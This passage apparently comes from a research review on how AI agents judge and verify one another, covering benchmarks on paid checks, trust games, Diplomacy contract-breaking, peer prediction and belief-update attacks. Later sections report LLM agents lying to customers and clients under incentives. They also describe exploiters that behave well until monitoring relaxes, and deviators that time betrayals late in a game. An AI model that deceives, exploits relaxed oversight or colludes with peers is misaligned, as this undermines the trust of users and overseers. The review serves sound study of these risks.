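The detector's task is also easier because the game always has exactly two deceivers. Outside a game, it would have to decide whether anyone was lying. Suppose a detector flags 80% of liars and 20% of honest speakers. If half of all speakers are lying, 80% of those it flags are liars, but if only one in twenty is lying, the figure falls to 17%. Saad and colleagues also measured only whether the detector could identify deceivers, not whether an agent that used it would be harder to fool.

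### Treating a teacher as a manipulator

Deliberate advice can be more useful than an overheard remark, because a teacher who wants a student to learn will choose the correction the student most needs. Advice therefore isn't suspect just because it is deliberate. In *Beyond Skepticism*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn against both naive trust and blanket skepticism toward teachers. They propose prompting a model to consider the teacher's aims and incentives before deciding how far to revise its beliefs.

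Their experiments, published in July 2026, don't measure the risk of excessive suspicion that they describe. They treat a smaller change of mind after deliberate teaching as better judgment, even when teacher and student share a goal. With their prompt and step-by-step reasoning, a model playing the student shifted by 0.38 after a cooperative teacher's correction and by 0.71 after accidentally seeing the teacher's own translation. The smaller shift after the correction could be a sign of excessive suspicion.

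The correlations that Chen and colleagues report for ten comparison models are identical, to three decimal places, to those of Wu and colleagues, even though the two papers describe different scenarios. Chen and colleagues' figures therefore can't count as independent evidence. Robinson and colleagues' protections caused a drop of 16 to 17 points when the advice was helpful, which is a much better measure of the harm excessive suspicion can do.

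### Why models believe bad sources

Missing knowledge explains some of these failures. Most models couldn't find the flaw in the marketing report even when it was all they had to read, and Qwen3.5-4B correctly identified the source with the better record only 19% of the time. But Qwen3.8-27B identified the better record almost every time and then ignored it. Restating facts a model already had, or telling it to think about a speaker's incentives, wouldn't help much if the model didn't understand why those facts or incentives mattered.

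More often, models seem not to apply what they know. Pradhan and Goley trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 Think. When a model read only one report, the classifiers could usually tell valid statistics from impossible ones, even on a subject they hadn't trained on, scoring 0.87 and 0.88 (0.5 is guessing). In the four-source chats, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. So in most chats, the models may not have checked the numbers at all, though a simple classifier could miss a more complicated signal.

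Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models agreeable and therefore prone to give in to users, but their experiments don't compare models with and without such training. Agreeableness also explains little about the conflicts that Zhang and colleagues studied, because a model that agreed with one source had to reject the other.

Pradhan and Goley's explanation fits their own results better. In published text, a suitable method is a fairly good sign of a reliable source, while the statistics are almost always possible, so training has done little to teach models to check them. Reinforcement learning on problems with verifiable answers may not help, because the numbers in those problems are usually meant to be taken as true. In the models they examined, it strengthened the response to methods but didn't teach the models to check the numbers. They suggest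 training on problems in which some of the given information is false.

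## When should an agent stop checking a partner's work?

The models that overlooked impossible statistics should have checked more. But checking takes time and money, and an agent that repeated all of its partners' work would gain nothing by having partners. It should pay for a check only if the result could change what it does, and only if the change would save more, on average, than the check costs:

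value of a check = expected loss without it − expected loss with it − fee

*Self-Certification of Representation Adequacy* (2026) applies this rule to paid verification and credits the general idea to Howard (1966) and DeGroot (1970).

### What a check is worth

Suppose a partner supplies a figure that has a 20% chance of being wrong. The agent can use it, spend 3 units to recalculate it, or first run a check that gives the right verdict 90% of the time. If the figure passes the check, the chance that it is wrong falls to 2.7%, and if it fails, the chance rises to 69%.

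| Loss from using a wrong figure | Best choice without a check | Best choice after a pass | Best choice after a fail | Most the agent should pay for the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | use it | use it | use it | 0 |
| 10 | use it | use it | recalculate | 1.02 |
| 15 | either | use it | recalculate | 1.92 |
| 100 | recalculate | use it | recalculate | 0.22 |
| 120 | recalculate | recalculate | recalculate | 0 |

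The check is worth most when the agent is undecided. With a possible loss of 4, the agent would use the figure even if it failed the check, because the expected loss of 2.77 is still less than the loss from recalculating. With a possible loss of 120, the figure would be too risky to use even if it passed. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves that, in general, a single check is worth nothing to the agent outside a certain range of stakes.

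High stakes alone therefore don't justify checking. If the check were perfect, though, the range would have no upper limit. The agent in the example should then pay up to 2.40 for the check however large the possible loss, because the check would have an 80% chance of saving the agent the 3 that recalculating would cost.

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, give an example of a check that has some value but costs more than it is worth. An archive team can pay 0.30 to test a junior source before relying on it. The test would reduce expected losses by only 0.046, so buying it raises the expected total cost from 10.009 to 10.262. Six of the seven language models in the study bought the test.

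### Decisions with a known best answer

The archive team appears in a benchmark of 324 invented scenarios, each with three decisions in a row. They cover 23 kinds of joint work, such as settling conflicting advice and dividing up review time. The instructions state how reliable each partner might be, how that could change, and what every action and failure costs. Chu and Huang could therefore calculate the best choice at every point:

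expected total cost of an action = its expected cost now + the expected cost of the best decisions afterward

In one scenario, an agent has to get three jobs done: a small one in area X, one in area Y, and a large one in X. In each area, there is a 70% chance that its partner is strong. A strong partner succeeds 90% of the time, and a weak one succeeds 30% of the time. The agent can delegate a job to the partner for free or pay for a backup that always works but gives no information about the partner. After the first job, a software change might alter how good the partner is at X.

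If the partner succeeds at the first job, it has a 73.5% chance of succeeding at the last one. A failure would cost 12, so delegating has an expected loss of 3.18. That is less than the 3.50 the backup costs, so the agent should delegate. If the partner fails at the first job, the expected loss from delegating the last one rises to 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. The partner's result in Y makes no difference, because its ability there is unrelated to its ability in X. An agent that used the backup for the first job would have no evidence about the partner's ability in X, and should buy the backup again for the last job.

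The seven models differed widely. The last three columns below cover smaller groups of scenarios that isolate particular decisions.

| Model | All three decisions right | Bought a test that wasn't worth it (of 32) | Skipped a test that was (of 42) | Paid a little more at first to learn about a partner (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 | 12 |
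| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 | 3 |

Qwen's and DeepSeek's scores are low partly because they sometimes gave unreadable answers, which ended the scenario. Most mistakes were also fairly small. On average, the models' choices fell short of the best available action by between 0.2% and 8% of the difference between the best and worst available actions.

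The models bought 108 unnecessary tests. In 61 of these cases, the test could not have lowered later costs even if it had been free, because no result would have led to a better decision. The agent in these scenarios works with two sources, one of which it might soon replace, and 107 of the 108 tests were of the source that would stay. Choosing that source makes some sense, since a test of the other might soon be out of date, but the tests still weren't worth buying.

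Claude Sonnet 5 bought a test in 29 of the 32 scenarios where it shouldn't have, and skipped one in only 2 of the 42 where it should have bought one. It bought tests almost regardless of whether they were useful. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was much better at telling useful tests from useless ones, though it made some other mistakes.

### Reacting to evidence and choosing well

An agent can respond to evidence in the right direction and still make the wrong choice. Chu and Huang tested this with 36 pairs of histories. The agent's decision should have differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and stayed the same in the other five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed or kept their decisions correctly in all 36 pairs, but they made the best choice in both histories in only 35, 31 and 34 pairs, respectively.

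In one pair, the agent had hired a partner on an ordinary contract. It should have kept that contract if the first job passed inspection and switched to a more expensive performance contract if the job failed. Gemini and Sonnet bought the performance contract after the pass and an even more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. Both were right to be more cautious after the failure than after the pass, but they were one step too cautious each time. A test that measured only whether trust fell after a failure would have missed the excess caution.

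### Learning from ordinary work

An agent can often learn about a partner without a separate test, by giving it work and observing the results. In one scenario, two advisers each suggest a route to the agent. Reserving both routes has a slightly lower expected immediate cost than using one adviser's route (1.837 versus 1.860), but the agent then learns only whether at least one route worked. If it uses one route, it learns whether that adviser was right and can use this knowledge in the next two rounds. As a result, the expected total cost is lower with one route (8.68) than with both (9.28).

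GPT-5.6 Sol made the best first choice in all fifteen scenarios with this structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 took the immediate saving in all fifteen, and Claude Sonnet 5 took it in fourteen.

Seven of these scenarios had a counterpart in which the agent could learn the same thing by buying an audit. Sonnet and Qwen each bought all seven audits, but Sonnet never delegated to learn, and Qwen did so once. Chu and Huang conclude that learning through work is a different skill from being willing to verify. That seems right, but Sonnet's seven audits are weak evidence that it recognized their value, because it also bought nearly every test that wasn't worth having.

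The models made a similar mistake when they could help a partner improve instead of testing it. In an assembly task, support would have raised one source's chance of success by 22.5 percentage points and the other's by 15.75. Supporting the second source was the better choice because more of the later work depended on it. Sonnet supported the first, which raised the expected total cost from 12.39 to 14.31.

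### Would knowing the probabilities help?

The models may have made some of these errors because they misjudged the probabilities. To test this, Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios and gave the seven models the exact probability of each possible state of their partner before every decision. They then compared 396 pairs of readable decisions made with and without the probabilities after the same history. With the probabilities, the models corrected 18 errors and made 10 new ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accounted for six of the corrections and five of the new errors.

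Qwen appeared to benefit most, as the number of scenarios it got completely right rose from 12 to 20. But only two of its decisions changed from a readable wrong answer to a right one, so most of the gain probably came from fewer unreadable answers. The models played each scenario only once under each condition, so some of the changes in both directions may be random.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) had more success with supplied probabilities in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. In their simplest problem, one of several boxes contains a prize, and each box the agent checks multiplies its eventual reward by γ, which is less than 1. With two boxes, one check reveals where the prize is, so the agent should guess immediately only if its probability for one box is more than γ. If each check reduces the reward by 10%, for example, it should guess only if it is more than 90% sure. Qwen3-8B, a small model,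 could follow the best policy when it had the probabilities.

Ding and colleagues also had models decide whether to look up a fact before answering a question. The models' stated confidence that they knew the answer was off by an average of about 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. A correction based on earlier answers cut this error to 0.03, and giving the models the corrected figures improved their decisions. Supplying probabilities may have made less difference in Chu and Huang's study because its scenarios already contained everything necessary to calculate them, whereas Ding's models lacked information they needed.

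### Checks that nobody suggests

Chu and Huang listed testing among the available actions, but an agent in a real workplace usually has to think of testing on its own. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations on tasks such as legal work, customer service and contract negotiation. It found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim by going back to a source. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but when one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, the others accepted this and stopped trying.

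One lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without checking the quotations, which another agent had supplied. The agents worked in separate environments with different permissions, so they couldn't have checked every claim themselves, but the complete absence of checks is still striking.

The models in these runs included Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Sonnet bought almost every test Chu and Huang offered it, so its failure to check here doesn't come from a general reluctance to verify. An agent may buy too many checks when they are offered and make none when they aren't. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the system itself checks their work.

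### How agents come to trust a teammate

Chu and Huang told the models how reliable their partners were likely to be. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) used an escape-room game to study how models form such expectations. Four agents each know the answer to one arithmetic puzzle, and they need all four answers to make a password. Each agent can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle but not the answer itself.

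In each round, an agent can do nothing, pay one coin to see a teammate's puzzle and solve it, or volunteer a password. The right password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins and scores the number it has left if it escapes, or zero if it doesn't.

Three of the agents in each game ran on the same language model. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. Models differ in how much they check unfamiliar partners, so Chen compared each model with a copy of itself that had no memory of earlier games. If a model checked much less when it could remember a partner's good record, Chen counted the difference as trust.

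| Model | Checks per game without memory | With memory, scripted partner always right | Change | With memory, scripted partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% | 2.32 |
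| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% | 5.17 |

The first four models clearly learned to check less. Chen describes the drop for GPT-5.4-mini as small but statistically significant in the main text, but as not significant in the appendix. The samples were small, with five runs of each model for the partner that was always right, ten for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 games without memory.

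These figures count checks on all three teammates, not only the scripted one. Without memory, GPT-5.1 directed only 7% of its checks at the scripted partner and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3%, so most of the drop must have come from checking the other two teammates less. The game is therefore better evidence of trust forming within a reliable team than of trust in one particular partner.

### After a failure

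A failure in the first game affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as much as it did without memory. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 kept some trust in their team, checking less than they did without memory but more than with a perfect partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked almost exactly as often as it did with a perfect partner, although Chen describes the failure as holding back trust in general. But when the scripted partner was right for three games and then wrong for two, Sonnet's checks rose from 2.20 to 2.87 per game and Opus's from 1.33 to 2.51.

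The models also differed in which partners they checked. After a partner failed once, in the first game, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at that partner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28%. The two Claude models aimed about a quarter of their checks at it, the share it would get if they checked all four puzzles equally. Chen describes this as re-checking the whole team. When a partner had failed in both of the first two games, though, both Claude models aimed more than half of their checks at it.

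The timing of the failures also mattered. The table shows the share of the Claude models' checks that went to a partner that failed twice, excluding the games in which it failed.

| Model | Failures in games 1 and 2 | Failures in games 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57% | 24% |

The number of mistakes can't explain this difference. By the sixth game, both partners have been right three times and wrong twice, so Jøsang and Ismail's formula gives each an expected reliability of 0.57. Giving more weight to recent results can't explain it either, because a receiver that did so would trust the partner that failed in game 5 less. Chen suggests that the models carry trust forward as a short story about each teammate, and that two failures in a row make "D is unreliable" a more natural story than two failures far apart. But agents aren't told when a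 partner fails, so they may also have missed the later failure or not connected it with the same partner.

Two failures in a row made the models check the partner at fault more closely than separate failures did, but the total number of checks hardly changed. Opus made 2.23 checks per game after failures in a row and 2.27 after separate ones, and Sonnet made 2.13 and 2.11.

The models' trust in the partner returned more slowly than it had formed. Suspicion faded over the later games as the partner kept being right, but for most models it hadn't disappeared by the end of the 11 games.

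### How much the rules punish checking

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never learned to check less, did worst under every pattern of failures. When the scripted partner was always right, it scored 0.86 coins per game, while GPT-5.1 scored 3.80. In the games with failures, 44% of its agents survived, compared with 84% of GPT-5.1's, and 99% of its deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. Chen concludes that requiring agents to check as much as possible is not a safety policy.

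The result depends heavily on the rules of the game. Suppose an agent has four coins, expects nobody else to volunteer this round, and doubts only one teammate's answer. If that answer has probability q of being wrong, volunteering immediately is worth 4 × (1 − q) coins. Checking first costs a coin and carries a one in four chance of dying before the next round, so it is worth 3 × 3/4, or 2.25 coins. Checking is therefore better only if the answer is more than about 44% likely to be wrong.

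| Rules | Chance of error above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| Chen's rules | 44% |
| No random deaths | 25% |
| Chen's rules, but a wrong password costs the volunteer a further 20 coins | 7% |

Under Chen's rules, an agent should take large risks to avoid a delay. Those rules may suit an emergency, but they are a poor model of a payment that could wait an hour. Chen acknowledges that the scores apply only to this game's payoffs. The effect of Flash's checking is also hard to separate from its other weaknesses, because Flash volunteered only about half as often as GPT-5.1 and may have been bad at deciding when to act.

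GPT-5.1's approach was best in all conditions of this game, but no other approach was consistently second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 when the partner was always right but only 1.92 when it failed in the first two games. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.08 and 2.71 in the same two conditions, so it would be the better of the two for a team that expected such failures.

### Asking models whom they trust

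It would be much easier to ask a model how far it trusts a partner than to run dozens of games, but the answers can be misleading. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They tried to build trust through a short friendly conversation, a scripted one, or instructions that described an existing relationship. They then measured trust in three ways:

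- **Questionnaire.** The model answered 18 questions about its partner, adapted from a scale for couples.
- **Investment.** It decided how much of a budget to entrust to its partner in 36 games, with budgets of up to $100,000.
- **Persuasion.** Its partner tried to change its mind about contentious questions, or about which of two politicians had done more good.

Every trust-building method made the models easier to persuade, even though the partner's arguments were identical. After a friendly conversation, DeepSeek-V3's questionnaire answers barely changed, but it was much easier to persuade and invested less when the stakes were high. Across versions of the trust-building methods, correlations between the three kinds of measure (questionnaire, persuasion and investment) ranged from low to strongly negative.

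These correlations show that what raises a model's stated trust may not make it more willing to rely on a partner, but they don't show that models with higher stated trust rely on their partners less. Results also differed between the two behavioral measures, as combining friendly conversation with instructions worked best for persuasion and worst for investment. A model that is easy to persuade may not hand over its money, so a developer needs to measure the specific kind of reliance that matters for their use.

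Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, found a similar gap in eight models from 2024. When asked to rate how much they trusted human experts and algorithms with 27 tasks, every model rated the humans higher on average. The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. Most of the models favored the algorithm, and some often bet on it even when it was the weaker predictor.

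Bo and colleagues repeated the study with six newer models in January 2026. The gap between ratings and bets had shrunk and changed direction, with ratings now favoring algorithms slightly more than bets did. The newer models were also much better at betting on the stronger predictor. In both years, the models gave their ratings without any information about performance, so a difference between ratings and bets isn't always a contradiction. But betting on a predictor with a clearly worse record is a mistake regardless of the ratings.

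### Checking less without stopping

An agent that stops checking altogether may never find out that its partner has changed, much as the suspicious receiver in the ultimatum game never tested its false belief. A partner may also behave well only until the checks stop. In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2026) define trust as reduced monitoring, as Chen does, and ask whether it can survive among partners who behave this way.

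In their model, two agents play about 50 rounds together, and each chooses in every round whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the version with the strongest conflict, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets more than 1, and the cooperator loses out. Checking what the partner did reduces an agent's payoff by 0.25. Agents tend to copy strategies with higher payoffs, so these strategies spread.

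An agent playing tit-for-tat repeats its partner's last move, so it has to check that move every round. A trusting agent starts with tit-for-tat, but after three cooperative rounds it checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches its partner defecting, it returns to tit-for-tat permanently. Over 50 rounds with a cooperative partner, monitoring costs 12.50 under tit-for-tat and about 3.70 under the trusting strategy.

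Perret and colleagues also included an exploiter that cooperates until it has earned trust and then always defects. They compare it to an AI system that behaves well in training and pursues other goals once oversight is relaxed. Trusting agents remained common despite the exploiters, and they increased cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong.

Occasional checks are enough because they limit how long an exploiter can benefit. In the model, defecting against a cooperator yields a payoff of at most 2.

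| How often the trusting agent checks | Rounds of defection before it notices, on average | Exploiter's total payoff | Payoff of a trusting partner that keeps cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of rounds | 4 | 10 | 46 |
| 4% of rounds | 21 | 45 | 49 |

In Perret and colleagues' simulations, reducing the checking rate from 25% to 4% lowered cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but raised it in two games with less conflict. At the lower rate, exploiting a trusting agent yields almost as high a payoff as cooperating with it. The right amount of checking therefore depends on what a partner could gain by cheating, as well as on its record. An occasional check can make cheating unprofitable even when the agent is almost sure that its partner is honest, but a formula based only on the current decision would leave out this benefit.

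Checking less also helps when partners make honest mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the retaliation can continue for the rest of the interaction. A trusting agent doesn't retaliate for mistakes in rounds it doesn't check. In the prisoner's dilemma, trusting strategies increased cooperation most when agents made mistakes in about 2% to 3% of their moves.

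Perret and colleagues fixed the checking rates in advance, so their model doesn't show which rates would evolve. Its agents also can't regain lost trust, which Chen's models partly allowed. Letting agents regain trust could restore cooperation after a mistake, but it would also give exploiters another chance. Exploiters would first have to cooperate long enough to earn that chance, and trusting agents could require a longer good record or check more often.

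## What reduces the need for suspicion?

Perret and colleagues' trusting agents could drop most of their checks because the few that remained made cheating unprofitable. Other arrangements can also reduce the need for suspicion, either by letting the receiver see more of what the sender knows or by changing what the sender gains from misleading it. Each depends on conditions that the receiver should confirm before it becomes less suspicious.

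### Claims that a sender can prove

In Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, a sender can say anything. If its claims must be backed by proof, it can no longer lie, but it can stay silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that this silence can reveal almost as much as the proof would.

Suppose Joan's prints are worth $100, $200 or $600, with equal probability, and she has a certificate proving the value of each one. Buyers pay what they expect a print to be worth.

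1. If Joan never showed a certificate, buyers would pay the average, $300. She would therefore gain by showing the certificate for a $600 print.
2. Buyers would then realize that a print without a certificate was worth $100 or $200, and would pay $150. Joan would now gain by showing the $200 certificates too.
3. Only the $100 prints are left, so buyers pay $100 for any print whose certificate she doesn't show.

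Economists call this unraveling. Buyers learn the value of every print without having to trust Joan, but only because they assume the worst when she says nothing.

The argument works only if certificates are free to show and hard to forge, and buyers know that Joan has them. Suppose she has no certificate for 40% of her prints, regardless of their value. Buyers then couldn't tell whether she was hiding a certificate or had none, so they would pay $225 for an uncertified print, and Joan would hide the $200 certificates. A receiver has the same difficulty with a software agent that may not have had access to the relevant records.

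People also tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders had withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

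This kind of generosity can stop the unraveling. Suppose 60% of Joan's buyers draw no conclusion from her silence and so pay $300 for an uncertified print. Even if the others pay only $100, she averages $220, so she has no reason to reveal that a print is worth $200. The trusting buyers then pay $300 for prints worth $150 on average. A designer could avoid this by having a software receiver assume the worst about any record that a sender is known to have but doesn't show.

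### Signals that cost more to fake

A claim that nobody can prove may still be credible if making it is harder for a dishonest sender than for an honest one. The economist Michael Spence introduced this idea in 1973 with a model in which a degree signals ability because able students find it easier to earn. The same idea explains why the skeptical seller learned more from a long walk for a fruit than from a short one.

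Suppose an agent gains $30 if a receiver believes its claim. To make the claim, it must leave a $200 deposit, which it loses if an audit rejects the claim. The audit catches a quarter of false claims and wrongly rejects 2% of true ones. On average, a liar loses $50 of the deposit and an honest sender loses $4. Only the honest sender can expect to profit, so the receiver can believe the claim.

A flat fee wouldn't work, because both kinds of sender would pay $20 and neither would pay $40. With a deposit below $120, lying would be profitable, and with one above $1,500, an honest sender would stay silent for fear of a wrongful rejection. The receiver therefore needs to know roughly what the sender stands to gain. If a successful lie were worth $60, the $200 deposit would no longer deter it.

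The deposit could also keep out senders that mean well but are often wrong. A sender whose claims were false 60% of the time would expect to lose $31.60, slightly more than it could gain. But it would have to know how unreliable it was, and an overconfident language model might pay the deposit anyway.

### Promises and punishment

When an agent makes a promise, it can't prove that it will keep it. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied promises in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players need each other's help to advance, so they negotiate before each turn. They then all move at the same time, and nothing binds them to what they agreed.

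The researchers started with programs that had learned to play without communicating, and added a way to make contracts about the next turn. In one version, two players could agree to stay out of each other's territory. In the other, they could agree on the exact move of every unit. The programs simulated how the turn might go under various contracts and looked for ones that would benefit both sides. When contracts were binding, programs that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as programs that couldn't negotiate, and programs that could agree only on peace won up to 56% more often.

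Kramár and colleagues then let some players break their contracts. The more sophisticated kind of contract-breaker assumed its partner would keep the contract and chose its best move on that basis. It won two to three times as often as players that always kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defenses. One kind of agent refused to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game. The other, a sanctioning agent, tried to make the deviator lose, choosing moves with the highest value of:

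own chance of winning − deviator's chance of winning

A sanctioning agent would, for example, prefer a move that gave it a 17% chance of winning and the deviator 10% over one that gave it 20% and the deviator 25%. Refusing to negotiate with deviators reduced their advantage, and sanctions reduced it further. When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, they won more often than the deviators did. These agents don't need a statistical alarm like the one in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, because everyone can see on the board whether a player kept its contract.

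Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until a betrayal would gain it a lot and the other players were too weak to retaliate. It kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

That near-perfect record would poorly predict whether the agent would keep its next contract. In games where it betrayed someone, it did so on average fewer than 20 turns from the end, and it won about 53% of those games. A partner that relied on the record alone would trust the agent too much just when a betrayal could decide the game. Late in the game, a player should judge a contract by what its partner could gain from breaking it and whether anyone could still punish the betrayal.

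Sanctions also depend on enough players being willing to accept worse chances for themselves in order to punish a deviator. Each player has a reason to leave the punishment to others, and Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was not completely stable. Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, suggest having the same players meet in several games or adding a reputation system.

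Cicero, a program from Meta that appeared in the same month, negotiated in English instead of through formal contracts and reached human-level play. But *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found its messages more transactional than those of top human players, who rely more on building alliances. Cicero's wins are therefore weak evidence that it had learned to earn trust.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) tested a public record without a built-in punishment. Twenty agents running on gpt-5-mini managed industry, armies and a shared natural resource for up to 40 turns. Each turn, they declared whom they would attack next, if anyone. Showing agents how truthful their neighbors had been left the overall rate of false declarations largely unchanged, but it seemed to help the group survive. The share of runs in which every agent died out fell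 from 13% to zero, though there were few runs.

### Rewards for agreeing with a peer

When nobody ever learns the truth, a designer can't audit a report or punish a false one, but can still compare the reports of several agents. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced one such method, peer prediction, in 2005. It rewards each agent according to how well its report predicts another agent's.

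Suppose two agents review the same program, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and each independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. If one agent thinks the program is good, the other has a 68% chance of agreeing. In the simplest version of the method, each agent earns 1 point when their reports match and 0 otherwise. If the other agent is honest, an honest report earns 0.68 points on average and a false one earns 0.32.

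But the two agents would earn even more by always answering "good". Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a correction in 2013 that amounts to subtracting how often the agents' reports match when they review different programs. Constant answers then earn nothing, but the agents can still agree on something irrelevant, such as calling long programs good and short ones bad.

| What both agents do | Reward for matching | Reward after the correction |
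|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Always answer "good" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Call the longer half of the programs good | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Peer prediction gives a receiver reason to trust the reports only if the reporters have no easier way to agree than by telling the truth. Language models are a particular concern because models with similar training could agree by relying on the same irrelevant cue, even without communicating.

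### Reasoning that a partner can inspect

A receiver would have to guess less about a sender if it could see how the sender reached its conclusion. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) proposes that agents keep a record of every change in the beliefs they act on. A language model turns an incoming message into a proposed change. Other software traces the evidence back to its original sources, then accepts the change, shrinks it, holds it for verification or rejects it. It logs the evidence, the checks and the decision.

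The system also limits how far one message can move a belief:

largest change = scale × evidence quality × (1 − uncertainty) × (1 − pressure)

The pressure score measures features such as urgency, appeals to authority and unsupported repetition. Suppose the scale is 1 and the uncertainty is 0.2. A message with an evidence score of 0.8 and a pressure score of 0.1 could move a belief by up to 0.58. A message with an evidence score of 0.3 and a pressure score of 0.6 could move it by only up to 0.10.

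A partner with access to such a record could check whether the evidence for a claim exists and whether several apparently separate sources go back to one. It could also see whether a series of small changes had together made a claim stronger than the evidence supports. If a strict requirement had softened into a caveat during a handoff, as in Sun and colleagues' study, the next agent might be able to trace the caveat back to the original wording.

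Li and colleagues tested a prototype, but only as protection for the agent that keeps the record. In a four-round test, a GPT-4o-mini agent accepted unsafe changes in 74 of 240 attacks when it worked alone, in 24 with a plain list of trusted sources, and in none with the full system. The full system also let through all 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared sources and accumulated changes, successful attacks rose back to 74. However, the attacks followed the patterns that the system looks for, so it might do worse against other kinds of attack.

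None of these tests had one agent read another's record and decide how far to trust it, so the benefit to a partner has been argued for but not tested. The record would also have to be accurate. Software outside the model writes the log, but a language model extracts the claims and evidence that go into it. A deceptive sender might also supply forged sources, a problem Li and colleagues leave to later tests.

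### Removing the reason to lie

Deposits and sanctions make lying less profitable, but the sender may still want the receiver to believe something false. If both agents have the same payoff, that motive disappears. Even bringing their interests closer helps, because the sender can then send more precise messages, as in Crawford and Sobel's model.

Three studies from 2026 suggest that a reason to lie is often enough to make language models lie, even without permission. If so, shared payoffs would do more good than if models lied mainly because their instructions allowed it. In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), two agents competed for a client's business, and each knew its own true costs and abilities. In one scenario, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needed 21 days, and the other charged at least $6,500, so neither could honestly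 offer what the client wanted. When each agent made a single bid, permission to lie raised the share of sessions with a false claim by only 4 to 8 percentage points, from an already very high level.

Permission made more difference in Bhandary and colleagues' game, where it raised the share of false declarations from 44% to 65%. But they counted any mismatch between an agent's declaration and its next move as a lie, even if the agent had changed its plans for a good reason. Most mismatches were threats that an agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. Only 0.4% to 2% of declarations were promises of peace followed by an attack, though that figure depends partly on how often agents promised peace.

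*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) separates lies from mistakes more carefully. Its test, KnownLieBench, puts 18 models in the role of customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the model is asked whether the customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. Only cases it answers correctly count toward its deception rate. The model then receives either a business reason to favor the company or a direct order to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation. The table includes the test's results for two models, with customers who initially had little trust in the agent.

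| Agents | What the figures measure | Reason to lie, lying not mentioned | Same reason, plus permission or an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models bidding for work | Sessions with a false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% (permission) |
| gpt-5-mini in the resource game | False declarations | 44% | 65% (permission) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash in customer service | Conversations with a lie | 9% | 88% (order) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in customer service | Conversations with a lie | 53% | 86% (order) |

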